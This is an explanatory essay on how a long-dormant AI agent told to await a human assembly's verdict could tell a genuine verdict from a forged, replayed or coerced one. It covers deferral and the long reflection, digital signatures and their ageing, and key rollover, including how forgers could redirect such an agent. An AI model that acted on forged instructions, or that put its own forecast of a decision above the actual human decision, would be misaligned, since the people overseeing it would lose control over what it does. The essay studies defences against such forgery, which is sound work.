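# How a long-lived AI agent can tell whether the verdict it awaits is genuine

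## An agent told to wait for a later decision

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal over time and chooses its own actions. Its designers usually settle the goal before the agent starts work, but they can leave part of it open and name who or what will decide it later, with instructions such as "hold this land until the town votes on it" or "do whatever the assembly of 2080 resolves". The part of the goal that defers the decision is a *deferral clause*. The vote, assembly or course of reflection that the clause names is the *designated process*. The decision it produces, which the agent must then carry out, is the *verdict*.

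Lawyers have written similar clauses into wills and trusts for centuries, and a human trustee seldom has much trouble with them. One who gets a letter about the town's vote can telephone the town hall, or ask a neighbour who was at the meeting. An agent that has waited fifty years, perhaps dormant for most of that time, may have only a message and some old knowledge about who has the right to send one. Philosophers and AI researchers have written a good deal about why an agent should defer, and to whom, but very little about how it would tell whether a decision it receives is genuine.

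### Why a designer would leave a goal open

The main reason to tell an agent to wait is doubt about what is right. In an interview excerpted in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020), the philosopher William MacAskill points to Aristotle, who thought hard about ethics and still believed slavery was justified because some people's good life depended on it. MacAskill infers that people today are probably making moral errors just as serious. A designer who takes this seriously will hesitate to build today's moral opinions into an agent that may outlast everyone who holds them.

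Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, considers how long such a machine might last. It argues that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human) would let people build institutions that pursue chosen values for millions of years. This could make bad values permanent, but a world with no stability could not protect good values either. The paper therefore suggests an institution that resists every kind of change apart from a small number that its founders approve in advance, for example through moral reflection or a democratic vote. A deferral clause is a simple way to write down such an exception. The paper also mentions groups so unsure of their values that they would rather leave the matter to future people, but would still want to keep conditions favourable for that later deliberation.

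Another, more everyday reason to have an agent wait is that an operating AI system needs a stable, authorised goal, while the people it serves need room to change their minds. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) starts from this observation and proposes exploring alternative goals in separate branches, away from the running system, and adopting a new goal only after the relevant decision process has authorised it. In the paper's example, a community weighs energy output against land preservation before deciding whether to revise an investment goal. A deferral clause extends the same arrangement over decades.

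A deferral clause covers one question and names one process. Deference in AI safety often means something wider. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) defines it as an AI system leaving certain decisions to humans, possibly even when the system believes it understands better what is right or what humans will later prefer. The clause's narrowness matters because deferring to whoever happens to be giving orders can do harm. For example, if the AI that runs a city's electrical grid let a single person decide to shut it down, many people might die.

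Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA also quotes, objects that the case for leaving things to posterity is strongest where it matters least. If careful, altruistic people will control the future, most bad outcomes are already ruled out. Gloor expects most future suffering to come from cases where events pass a point of no return before such people get any control. This seems right as far as it goes, and it also applies to the waiting agent. A deferral clause is only as good as the designated process is on the day it decides, so an agent that cannot tell a healthy assembly from a ruined one gets little of the benefit the designer intended.

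### Extrapolated volition and the long reflection

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gave an early and detailed version of the idea in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He complained that people who proposed moral rules for AI never included an escape clause in case the rules were wrong. He proposed that the AI work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had become more like the people they wish they were, and that it act where those extrapolated wishes agree. His example is a man called Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. Since the diamond is in box B, Fred wants box B in the sense Yudkowsky cares about, even though he decided on box A.

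Parts of this design resemble waiting. The AI should keep options open where humanity's course depends on choices people have not yet made. When the extrapolation becomes too chaotic to read, a young AI of this kind leaves the problem pending rather than guessing, and calls a programmer, suspends itself, or shuts down under control. Yudkowsky also expected direct voting to replace the arrangement once people's actual decisions had caught up with their considered wishes. Until then, nobody gives the AI a verdict. The designer sets up the question so that approximating the answer is a matter of "simple fact", and the AI finds the answer by reasoning about what it knows of human minds.

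Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement of the proposal, argues that if the ancient Greeks had built a superintelligence (an AI far beyond human ability) and given it their own values, they would have had it pursue glorious deaths in battle. Telling it to do "what is right" would not have prevented this, because a machine needs a computable question and the word "right" does not supply one.

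MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord wanted people to do the reflecting themselves. In what they call the *long reflection*, humanity would first bring the risk of extinction close to zero, then take a very long time to work out what is of value before doing anything irreversible. MacAskill imagines perhaps ten billion people debating for 10,000 years. He says the key thing with the question of where society ought to be heading is to "punt it". He calls it reckless to tell very capable AI systems to find out what is right and then do it, even though he has some sympathy for the view that there are moral facts to find. In his view, AI systems could supply arguments while people made the judgments, at least until some gradual handover. He left the structure of the long reflection for others to work out.

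In 80,000 Hours' *#72*, a 2020 podcast interview, Ord describes a plan in which humanity makes itself safe, reflects, and then carries out what the reflection recommends. The reflection would be "as long as it needs to be". It should reach the kind of conclusion that people in a thousand years would still agree with, since the choices that follow may be impossible to revise. When the interviewer, Arden Koehler, asks whether the reflection would turn into ordinary politics, Ord grants that people may fight fiercely once they see that they could put the answers into practice.

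An agent instructed to do "what humanity concludes after reflection" has no date or closing act to watch for. Nobody has the job of announcing that the reflection is over, and a lull in the debate, a compromise under pressure and a real conclusion could look much alike from outside. The essay *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* doubts that humanity could reach such a period or sustain it, so the agent might also find documents that read like results but come from a reflection that broke off halfway. MacAskill's *Viatopia* (Forethought, 2026) treats the long reflection as one proposal among several for a good intermediate state of society. It calls for decision processes that help people realise what they value, and for enough stability that nobody can easily overturn those processes. How a machine would identify the result is still an open question.

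The lock-in paper comes closest to describing an engineering method. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman explain how an institution could keep its goal intact by storing it redundantly in many places, correcting random errors in the copies, and storing minds it can rerun to interpret hard cases. Such methods would preserve a deferral clause very well, but they protect what the agent has already stored, and a verdict comes from outside. Error correction would preserve a forged message as well as a genuine one. Forethought's paper notes that a dominant institution could probably prevent revolutions and still let the population change the system by voting. To do that, the institution would have to distinguish a vote from a revolution disguised as a vote, and the paper does not discuss how.

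### Events and computations

Suppose an agent receives two messages. One states the ten-thousandth digit of pi and the other states the result of a vote in a distant city. The agent can check the digit by calculating it, whoever sent the message. It cannot calculate the result of the vote, because that depended on what some people did on a particular day. To authenticate an event like this, the agent needs traces that the event left, such as records, witnesses or signatures, and some reason to think those traces would not exist if the event had not happened.

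A verdict may be an event, such as what the assembly resolves, or the result of an idealisation, such as what humanity would want if it knew more, which the agent has to work out. The agent still needs evidence to work out the second kind. Yudkowsky's AI would need detailed models of actual people, and someone could feed it false data about them. He imagines it reporting 99 per cent confidence that between 78 and 82 per cent of people would agree on some proposition. But the agent would not have to judge whether any message it receives is the verdict.

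Even a computed decision can still depend on an event. Yudkowsky considers appointing a Last Judge, a person who looks at the extrapolated outcome before the AI acts on it and returns a single bit, 1 for go ahead or 0 for stop. Arbital's version suggests putting this person in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is 0, so that the programmers learn nothing else and have no chance to tinker. Because the bit is an event, the AI would have to know that it came from the judge and that nobody had forced it. Yudkowsky says that a Last Judge is "nontrivial to set up safely".

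A designer might hope to avoid authentication by telling the agent to do what the assembly *would* decide under good conditions, regardless of any messages it receives. But this gives the agent's model of the members the authority that the clause meant to give to the members themselves, which is close to the shortcut that MacAskill calls reckless. Yudkowsky would reply that people's actual decisions often miss what they want, as Fred's did. They disagree about which kind of clause to write. Once a designer has specified a real vote, though, an agent that acts in 2079 because it is 95 per cent sure of what the assembly will choose has obeyed its own forecast instead of the vote, however good the forecast is.

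The content of a message is also a poor guide to whether it is genuine. Yudkowsky writes that much of the America of 2000 would have horrified Americans of 1800, including much that later generations count as progress. Arbital gives a similar example of Greeks who glimpse the future and are shocked by how few glorious deaths it contains. Designers write deferral clauses so that later people can reach conclusions that earlier people would not have reached. An agent that rejects a verdict because it looks wrong by the standards of its founding year therefore defeats the clause's purpose. Content still provides some evidence, and an order to pay everything to the person who delivered the message deserves some suspicion, but the agent has to rely mostly on where the message came from and how it arrived.

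### The assembly of 2080

The rest of the discussion uses one example. In 2030 the founders of a public reserve switch on an agent to guard it for fifty years. In 2080 an assembly of 150 members will decide what to do with the reserve by a two-thirds vote, which takes 100 votes if every member votes. Fifteen officers of the assembly hold shares of a secret key, and a set number of them must act together to sign a message. The agent has the matching public key, which it can use to check the digital signature.

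The members decide and the officers sign, as separate acts. The officers could sign a resolution that the assembly never passed. They could also refuse to sign one that it did pass, or be unable to sign it because too many of them have lost their shares.

The agent exists in many copies. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes a similar arrangement for an AI that enforces a constitution, in which people store copies of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained neural network) in several locations and reload the original to check that later versions still hold to their first goals. This helps preserve the agent's goals but does little to keep its knowledge of the world current. A copy that went dormant in 2041 and wakes in 2080 still has its deferral clause, but its information is 39 years out of date. It does not know who sits in the assembly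 or whether the officers have changed their key. It may not even know what year it is until somebody tells it, and that person may be the one who wants it to act.

### Four questions and two errors

When a message arrives that claims to be the verdict, the agent has four things to find out.

1. *Did it come from the designated process?* Perhaps enough officers signed it, but the assembly never met.
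2. *Is it unaltered?* The assembly voted to spend a tenth of the reserve, and the text that reaches the agent reads "all".
3. *Is it complete and final?* The resolution is real, but the members passed it in the morning and amended it in the afternoon, or it refers to an annex that never arrived.
4. *Was it freely reached?* The record shows 104 votes in favour and does not mention the soldiers in the hall.

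A message can come from the right assembly, complete and unaltered, and still record a vote held at gunpoint. The questions also call for different evidence. A signature helps with origin and alteration because it ties a text to a key, but it doesn't show that the officers who hold the key are reporting what the members decided. Finality is harder to establish because the agent needs to know that no later amendment exists, and a copy that has just been activated is poorly placed to know that. Whether the vote was free depends on the conditions around it, which anyone who coerced the members will want to hide.

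A decision can also be more or less free, and the clause has to say how free is enough. Ord wants the long reflection to track the truth, not to settle on whatever the current balance of power produces once both sides are too tired to keep fighting. That standard is too strict for the assembly of 2080, because nearly every vote that any parliament has ever taken would fail it. The clause has to require less for a verdict to be "freely reached" than for it to be "well reached", or the agent will never find a verdict it can obey.

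The agent can make two kinds of error: *false acceptance*, which is obeying a message that is not the genuine verdict, and *false rejection*, which is refusing or ignoring the genuine verdict. An agent that obeys nothing never commits a false acceptance, but it is certain to commit a false rejection if the assembly issues a verdict. Yudkowsky's rule of leaving a doubtful question pending may avoid both errors when the question depends on a computation that has not settled. When the agent is waiting for an event, however, the genuine verdict may already have arrived, in which case leaving the question pending is a false rejection for as long as the wait lasts. How much harm that does depends on what the reserve is for.

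The two errors also build up differently over time. Suppose 200 false messages reach the agent over the years, and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of passing its checks. The chance that all 200 fail is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent, so the agent has about an 87 per cent chance of obeying at least one. To get that down to 1 per cent, the checks must let through no more than about one false message in 20,000. Assuming independence is optimistic, because a forger can learn from each failure. There is only one genuine verdict, but the assembly can resend it with better evidence if the agent refuses it. This helps if the first refusal was bad luck, but not if the agent holds the wrong key. Extra copies of the agent don't reduce either error if they all run the same checks on the same information, because they will all make the same mistake.

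## How a signature ties a verdict to its source, and how long it holds

A digital signature made with the officers' secret key gives the agent good evidence that a message came from someone who could use that key, and that nobody changed the message on the way. For the assembly of 2080, the mathematics behind the signature has to remain unbroken for fifty years.

### Making and checking a signature

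Every signature scheme has three steps. The signer generates a pair of keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other. The signer then combines the secret key with a message to compute a signature. Anyone who has the message, the signature and the public key can check whether the signature is valid.

RSA, a signature scheme from the 1970s that is still widely used, can be illustrated with small numbers. The signer picks two primes, say 5 and 11, and publishes their product, 55, together with an exponent, 3. The signer also uses the primes to calculate a secret exponent, here 27. To sign the number 2, the signer raises it to the power 27, divides by 55 and keeps the remainder, 18. To check the signature, the agent calculates 18³ = 5,832, divides by 55 and gets a remainder of 2, which matches the number signed. The check requires only 55 and 3, but finding 27 requires the two primes, so anyone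 who can factor the product can forge signatures. Real keys use primes of about 300 digits.

A verdict is longer than a single number, so the signer first puts the text through a *hash function*, which turns any text into a number of fixed length. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly find two texts that give the same number. If someone changes "a tenth" to "all" in the verdict, the number changes and the signature check fails.

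*Secure Signature Schemes Based on Interactive Protocols* (Cramer and Damgård, 1994) uses a strict definition of security from Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest. A forger may get the signer to sign any messages the forger likes, choosing each one after seeing the earlier signatures. The scheme is secure only if the forger still can't produce a valid signature on any other message, even a meaningless one.

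If a scheme meets this standard, a valid signature shows that someone able to use the secret key signed exactly these bytes. It doesn't show that the signer was an officer, because a thief with the key would produce the same signature. It also doesn't show that the members voted or that the officers signed willingly. Nor does it show when the text was signed, because the signer can write any date in it.

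### What the signed text has to contain

Suppose that in 2034 the officers sign the words "Approved: release the money", meaning the money for a new roof. The signature stays valid, and anyone who kept a copy can send it to the agent in 2080. Security engineers call this a replay attack. The attacker needs an old message that is vague enough, but no skill in cryptography.

*Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, 2026) studies a related problem, in which an AI agent asks a protected service to do something. In its model, a request states the requester, the action, the resource, the context, the version of the policy that applies, a time, and a *nonce*, a number used only once. Leaving something out of the proof makes a particular kind of reuse possible. If the proof doesn't cover the requester's identity, somebody else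 can use it, and if it doesn't cover the request, it can authorise an action that nobody meant to approve.

The same applies to a verdict. The text should name the assembly, the agent, the deferral clause and the date. If it doesn't name the agent, this agent could accept an order meant for the guardian of another reserve, and if it doesn't name the clause, the answer to one question can pass for the answer to another. It should also contain the hash of every annex, so the agent can tell when one is missing or wrong. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández also want a single fixed way to encode each request, because two parties can otherwise read the same one differently. For example, the date 03/04/2080 is in March in some countries and in April in others.

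A date is little use to a copy that has just woken up and doesn't know what year it is. If the copy can send messages, it can generate a random number and ask the officers to include it in the verdict they sign. Nobody could have known the number beforehand, so a valid reply must be newer than the request. This rules out an old recording, but the copy can't tell from the reply whether the people who hold the key are still the officers.

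Most recent work on agents and cryptography deals with the reverse problem, how an agent can prove something to others. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes credentials that let a website confirm that it is dealing with an AI agent acting for a particular person, with that person's permission. The paper also covers mutual checks, such as a hospital's agent and an insurer's agent verifying each other before they settle a claim. But its proposal builds on existing login services and digital identities, such as email accounts, which somebody has to keep running, and an agent that wakes after 39 years may not find any of them.

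### A code that no computer can break

The officers and the agent could instead share a secret. They agree on a prime number *p* and two random secret numbers, *a* and *b*. For a message *m*, written as a number smaller than *p*, the officers compute a tag:

tag = *a*·*m* + *b* mod *p*

Here "mod *p*" means the remainder after dividing by *p*. With *p* = 101, *a* = 12, *b* = 30 and *m* = 7, the sum is 12 × 7 + 30 = 114, so the tag is 13. The agent does the same calculation and accepts the message if the tags match.

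Suppose a forger intercepts message 7 with its tag and wants to send message 8 instead. The right tag is 25, because 12 × 8 + 30 = 126, which leaves a remainder of 25 when divided by 101. The forger knows that 7*a* + *b* leaves a remainder of 13, but for each of the 101 possible values of *a*, exactly one *b* fits. Every value of *a* is still equally likely, and so is every tag for message 8. The forger's chance of guessing the right tag is 1 in 101, or 1/*p*, and a faster computer doesn't improve it, because the intercepted message doesn't contain the information the forger needs. With a 128-bit prime, the chance is roughly 1 in 10³⁸.

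The officers can use each pair of secrets only once. A forger who sees two tags made with the same pair, 13 for message 7 and 25 for message 8, can subtract the first tag from the second to get *a* = 12, then work out *b*.

No future discovery in mathematics can weaken this code, which makes it attractive for a fifty-year wait. But the agent needs *a* and *b* to check a tag, and anyone who has *a* and *b* can make one. The agent exists in many copies, so whoever reads the memory of one copy can forge a verdict for all of them. The founders could give each copy its own secrets, but the officers would then have to keep every set for fifty years, and a duplicate or restored backup would still share its secrets with the original. The agent could also write its own verdict, and nobody could tell from the tag that the assembly hadn't sent it.

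With a public-key signature, someone who reads every copy of the agent learns only the public key, which is not secret. (Someone who can change a copy's memory could still swap the key for another, which no signature scheme prevents.) But a forger with unlimited computing power could work out the secret key from the public one by trying every possible secret key until one matched. The scheme is safe only while that search is too slow and nobody has found a fast enough shortcut.

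### How public-key assumptions have aged

Most systems don't need a key to last long. If somebody learns in 2060 how to forge a website's signature from 2026, it will hardly matter, because the website will have changed its keys many times by then. But the agent's key may stay the same for the whole wait, so a forger has all that time to work on it and needs to succeed only once.

In September 2026, the record for factoring RSA challenge numbers, which had stood at 829 bits since 2020, was broken twice. Eric Lu, of the AI company Cognition, first factored an 862-bit number. Cook's *New RSA number factored* puts the security of a key that size at 74 bits, so breaking it is about as hard as guessing a random 74-bit number. Reports conflict over whether Cognition's coding agent, Devin, helped, and Scientific American wrote that Lu seemingly used no AI. Steve Weis of Anthropic then reached 896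 bits with the help of the company's AI model, Claude. According to The Business Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge*, this took about ten days and thousands of powerful chips, and it didn't yield a faster method. Even with modern hardware and coding help, known methods are still far from factoring the 2048-bit keys in common use.

But a forger can sometimes produce a valid signature without factoring the key. In the small example above, the signature on 2 is 18 and the signature on 3 is 42. Multiplying the signatures gives 756, which leaves a remainder of 41 when divided by 55, and 41 is a valid signature on 6, which the signer never signed. Real RSA signatures include fixed formatting, called padding, to stop forgers from combining them like this.

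In September 2026 researchers exploited the same weakness on a much larger scale and forged unpadded 1024-bit signatures without recovering the secret key. Schneier (2026) points out that the method dates from 2007 and that only the working implementation is new. The attack took 1,380 core-years, equivalent to one processor core running for 1,380 years. *Новая атака снижает стойкость RSA и не требует факторизации* (Хакер, 2026), a Russian-language report, puts factoring the same key at 500,000 to a million core-years. The forger first needs temporary access to a device that applies the secret key to any number it receives, and can then forge signatures offline. If the assembly's officers lent out a badly configured signing device in 2050, they could make forgeries possible in 2080, even with the device back in its safe.

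Two months later, AI agents at Google DeepMind found weaknesses that affect padded signatures as well. Padding on a 1024-bit key stops protecting the signature once an attacker controls about half of the signed block, according to the Russian news report *Устаревшее шифрование раскрыто за секунды* (2026). The new attack improves on the best earlier one by a factor of 1,600. A second result cuts the work of factoring each additional 1024-bit key by a factor of 30 when an attacker works on many at once. Neither result threatens keys of 2048 bits or more, and most users gave up the shorter ones years ago, but a machine that was never updated may still have one. Cosmic (2026) describes a researcher who factored the keys of a 1990s certificate authority, an organisation that signs other people's keys to vouch for them. A computer that has accepted that authority since the 1990s would now accept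 anything the researcher signed with those keys.

Quantum computers are the larger long-term threat to RSA, and they also threaten elliptic-curve signatures, a newer family with much shorter keys. An algorithm by Peter Shor would break both on a large enough quantum computer. No such machine exists, but estimates of the necessary size have dropped quickly. In 2021 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that breaking a 2048-bit RSA key would take 20 million noisy qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer), and in 2025 Gidney cut this to under one million. Papers cited in *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues* (2026) lower the estimate to 100,000 qubits, or to as few as 10,000 if the qubits are single atoms.

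Pappalardo (2026), in *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, estimates that breaking the same RSA key would take about 23,000 qubits and 3.14 days, using a superconducting design that suppresses one common kind of error. Breaking a 256-bit elliptic-curve key would take at most 30,000 qubits and one hour. AI is also speeding up this work. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis*, used a search guided by language models to cut the number of the most resource-intensive logical operations by up to 79 per cent from Gidney's 2025 design. These estimates assume different hardware, so they can't be read as a single trend, and nobody has yet carried out any of these attacks. Still, the estimates have fallen from 20 million qubits to between 10,000 and a million in five years, which is a serious concern for anyone choosing a key that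 has to last fifty years.

The most abrupt change came in December 2026. The US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that AI companies had made discoveries affecting encryption now in use, without naming the algorithms. Google then announced in *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* that from 15 March 2027 Chrome will reject certificate authorities' keys on P-256, the most widely used elliptic curve. In CNA's *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning*, the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi sees no sign that the browser makers believe P-256 can be broken in practice today. Website owners got a little over three months' notice, but an agent that went dormant in 2041 would get no notice of a similar change made while it was dormant.

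Governments already plan to retire both families. The White House's executive order *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026) directs federal agencies to move their most important systems to post-quantum signatures, which are meant to resist quantum computers, by the end of 2031. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports that a budget office memo sets 2035 for the remaining systems. Britain has the same two target years. If the founders give the agent an RSA key in 2030, they will be choosing a scheme that the US government plans to abandon by 2035, 45 years before the assembly meets.

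The replacements are newer and less tested. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), HAWK, a candidate for a new US standard, had withstood two years of expert review when Claude found a better attack in about 60 hours of work. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack reduced the work needed to recover a secret key from 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. HAWK's developers withdrew it the next day, according to Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate*.

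HAWK and ML-DSA, the signature standard that the NSA requires for national security systems, both rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that solves some of the problems behind ML-DSA faster than earlier methods, but only for keys far larger than anyone uses. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that Anthropic still rates ML-DSA as one of the strongest schemes available, though the result lowered its long-term confidence in lattices with the kind of structure ML-DSA uses.

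This matters little to a website, which can switch to another scheme if ML-DSA starts to look weak. The agent is more like a device with a built-in signature check that its owner may find hard to update during the device's working life. *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (The Block, 2026) reports that the NSA is worried about such devices.

### Signing with nothing but a hash function

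In the 1970s, the computer scientist Leslie Lamport devised a signature scheme that needs only a hash function nobody can run backwards, and uses no factoring, curves or lattices. With a 256-bit hash, it works as follows.

1. *Making the keys.* The signer draws 256 pairs of long random numbers and keeps them secret. The public key is the list of their 512 hashes.
2. *Signing.* The signer hashes the verdict, which gives 256 bits. For each bit, the signer reveals one number from the corresponding pair: the first if the bit is 0 and the second if it is 1. The 256 revealed numbers are the signature.
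3. *Checking.* The agent hashes the verdict itself, so it knows which number from each pair it should have received. It hashes each of those numbers and compares the result with the public key.

If a forger attaches the signature to a different text, the new text's hash will differ from the original's in at least one bit, and usually in about half of them. The forger needs the number that the signer did not reveal for each of those bits, and the public key contains only that number's hash.

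Each key can safely sign only one text. Signing a second text reveals more of the key's numbers, and a forger can combine the two sets to sign other texts. After ten signatures, there is about a 78 per cent chance that a forger could sign a randomly chosen new text using only numbers that are already public. This makes Lamport's scheme awkward for a bank or a website, which sign many texts, but the assembly of 2080 has only one verdict to send. The officers can safely resend the same text, since its signature is the same each time. If several copies of the agent each ask for a reply containing their own random numbers, the officers can put all those numbers into one text and sign that.

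The founders may still want spare keys, in case the officers sign a text with a mistake in it. They can make sixteen one-time keys, hash the public keys in pairs, hash the results in pairs, and continue until one hash is left. The agent stores only that last hash. Each signature then comes with its one-time public key and the four neighbouring hashes that connect that key to the stored hash. The weak point is record-keeping, because the officers may reuse a key without realising it if someone restores the signing device from an old backup.

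SLH-DSA, which the US standards institute NIST published in 2024, removes the need for records. It joins many such trees into an enormous structure and signs the text itself with keys that can survive a few uses. The signer picks one of these keys in a way that looks random, so heavy reuse of any single key is extremely unlikely. SLH-DSA signatures are large, at about 8,000 to 50,000 bytes, compared with 64 for a signature on P-256. This matters for a network that handles millions of signatures a day, but makes no practical difference to an agent that will check one verdict. Biometric Update's *Anthropic’s findings leave digital identity’s post-quantum transition on track* notes that the new lattice attack doesn't affect SLH-DSA.

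Hash-based schemes also have a theoretical advantage for a long wait. Cramer and Damgård recount a series of results, ending with one by John Rompel, which show that secure signatures are possible if and only if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. If every one-way function failed, no other signature scheme could be secure either.

Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green on how AI might change the field. Green mentions "Minicrypt", a hypothetical world in which one-way functions exist but public-key encryption is impossible. In that world the officers could send the agent a secret message only if they already shared a key with it, but the agent could still check their signature.

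This doesn't guarantee that any particular hash function will last until 2080. SHA-1, once a standard, failed after about twenty years, when researchers produced two documents with the same hash. Quantum search would also roughly halve the effective length of a hash, so 256 bits would give the protection of 128. The founders can allow for this by using a longer hash, which takes very little extra work.

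### Requiring several signatures at once

The founders can give the agent three public keys from unrelated schemes, for example SLH-DSA, ML-DSA and an elliptic curve, and require a valid signature for each, so that a forger would have to break all three. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 cryptographers that assessed Anthropic's lattice results, recommends the same principle in Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors*. It encourages people to combine schemes "based on different mathematical foundations" and to build systems in which they can quickly replace any one of them. A dormant agent can rely on a combination of schemes, but it can't quickly replace one.

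A strict rule also gives the officers more ways to fail. They may lose one of the secret keys, or find in 2080 that nobody has working software for one of the schemes. Suppose, for illustration, that each scheme has a 10 per cent chance of being broken by 2080 and a 5 per cent chance of being unusable for signing by the officers, and that all these events are independent.

| Signatures the agent requires | Chance that a forger can succeed | Chance that the officers cannot sign |
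|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.1% | 14.3% |
| Any two | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| Any one | 27.1% | 0.01% |

Requiring all three signatures nearly eliminates forgery but leaves a one-in-seven chance that the agent can never accept the genuine verdict. With these numbers, requiring any two looks like a better compromise, although a founder who feared forgery much more than delay might prefer to require all three. The numbers assume that the schemes fail independently, which is optimistic. A single discovery could break two lattice schemes, or three different schemes that all hash the verdict with the same function, so each scheme should use its own hash function.

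The founders can also shorten the time a forger has to work. An attack on RSA, ML-DSA or elliptic-curve signatures starts from the public key, so the agent can store only the key's hash while the officers keep the public key private until they send it with the verdict. Until then, a forger has only the hash to work from. Bitcoin users get similar protection when they receive money at an address that is only the hash of a key.

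The protection lasts until the officers first use the key. Pappalardo estimates that a suitable quantum computer could recover an elliptic-curve secret about an hour later. Copies of the agent that received the verdict promptly would be safe, but one that resumed running the following week could find a genuine verdict and a forged one, both with valid signatures.

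## Replacing keys, and false histories signed with old ones

The officers of the assembly could replace each key every few years, as most organisations do, to give a forger less time to work on it. But then the agent has to learn which key is current, and a message about a new key can be forged just like a message about a verdict.

### The old key signs the new one

*Key rollover* is the planned replacement of one trusted key by another. Suppose the officers serve five-year terms. In 2035 the outgoing officers use their key to sign a statement naming the incoming officers' key. The agent already trusts the old key, so it checks the signature, stores the new key and stops accepting the old one. If this happens every five years, ten statements link the key of 2030 to the key of 2080. A copy that was inactive during some rollovers can catch up by checking the statements it missed in order.

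A thief who has the officers' key can also sign a rollover statement that names the thief's own key. An agent that accepts the statement will obey the thief's verdict and refuse the real one, so a single theft can cause both kinds of error. The officers can't fix this with another rollover, because they would have to sign it with a key the agent no longer accepts.

A waiting period reduces this risk. The agent notes a proposed key but doesn't trust it until some weeks have passed, which gives the real officers time to notice the theft and object. The officers can also commit to the next key in advance. When they introduce the key for 2035, they include the hash of the key for 2040 and keep the 2040 key's secret half in a different safe. The agent will accept only a replacement key that matches the hash, so a thief has to break into both safes.

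### Revocation and dates

Officers who discover a theft can *revoke* the key, which means announcing that nobody should trust it any more. They can sign the announcement with the stolen key itself, since a thief who wants to forge verdicts has no reason to cancel it. A thief who only wants to do damage could cancel it and leave the agent unable to accept anyone, unless the founders had given it a spare key.

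Revoking a key protects a copy only if the copy learns of the revocation. Someone who wakes a copy in 2080 to show it a forged verdict won't mention that the officers revoked the key, and the copy can't conclude anything from not having heard of a revocation. The founders could instead have each key expire after six years unless the officers renew it. But a copy that sleeps longer than that would wake with no valid key, so it would refuse the genuine verdict along with the forgeries.

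Even when a revocation arrives, the agent has to decide whether to accept texts signed earlier. Suppose the officers sign the verdict on 3 March 2080, someone steals the key on 10 April, and the officers revoke it the next day. The thief can still sign a different text and date it 2 March. If the agent rejects everything signed with the stolen key, it rejects the genuine verdict too, and if it accepts everything dated before the theft, it accepts the forgery. It needs evidence of the date from someone other than the signer, such as a public register that recorded the verdict's hash on 3 March.

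Often nobody knows exactly when a key was stolen or what the thief signed with it. In 2011 intruders at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, issued at least 531 false certificates. They also tampered with the logs, so investigators couldn't be sure they had found them all, and browser makers stopped trusting everything DigiNotar had signed, including its genuine certificates. More recently, *Týden s technologiemi* (2026), a news column in the Czech newspaper Hospodářské noviny, reports a leak of keys from the Indian authority eMudhra in October 2026.

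*Forward-secure signatures* protect old signatures if the secret key is later stolen. The public key stays the same for the whole fifty years, but the secret key changes at the end of each period and the signer erases the previous one. The cryptographer Ross Anderson suggested the idea in 1997, and Mihir Bellare and Sara Miner published a formal definition and a scheme in 1999.

A simple version uses one-time keys under a single stored hash. The officers draw a random number for 2030, hash it to get the number for 2031, and so on through 2080. Each year's number generates that year's one-time key. When a year ends, the officers erase its number. In 2060 they can still compute the numbers for all later years but can't reverse the hash to recover the one for 2059.

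Someone who steals the number for 2060 therefore can't sign with the key for 2035, but can sign with the key for 2080, because the later numbers follow from the stolen one. So forward security doesn't stop the thief from forging a verdict that the agent expects after 2060. It is more useful for protecting a chain of old rollover statements, provided the officers actually erase the old numbers.

### The internet changes its root key

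In October 2026 a rollover, or replacement of a trusted key, showed how well a large population of machines on the internet can follow such a change. The Domain Name System (DNS) turns names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. An extension called DNSSEC adds signatures so that a *resolver*, a server that looks up names for its users, can detect forged answers. All the signatures lead back to one root key, which every resolver that checks them must already have. This key is the resolver's *trust anchor*, which it accepts without further proof and uses to check everything else.

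No higher authority can vouch for a new root key, so the old key has to sign it, as Geoff Huston explains in *Rolling the root key* (2026), from APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet registry. A resolver that follows the standard procedure trusts the new key only after waiting at least 30 days and seeing it in at least two validated key lists. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) points out that a forger would have to control the infrastructure for over a month before resolvers accepted a bogus key.

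The 30-day rule works because resolvers normally hear from the real operator during those 30 days. If a resolver receives a valid list that doesn't contain the new key, it restarts the count. Waiting would not protect a copy of the agent that hears only from a forger, however long it waited.

IANA, which manages the root, gives the timetable in *Trust Anchors and Rollovers*. It added the new key to the root's published list on 11 January 2025 and began signing with it on 11 October 2026, which gave resolvers 21 months to pick it up. It plans to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027. The long standby period also lets IANA switch early in an emergency, because most resolvers will already trust the next key.

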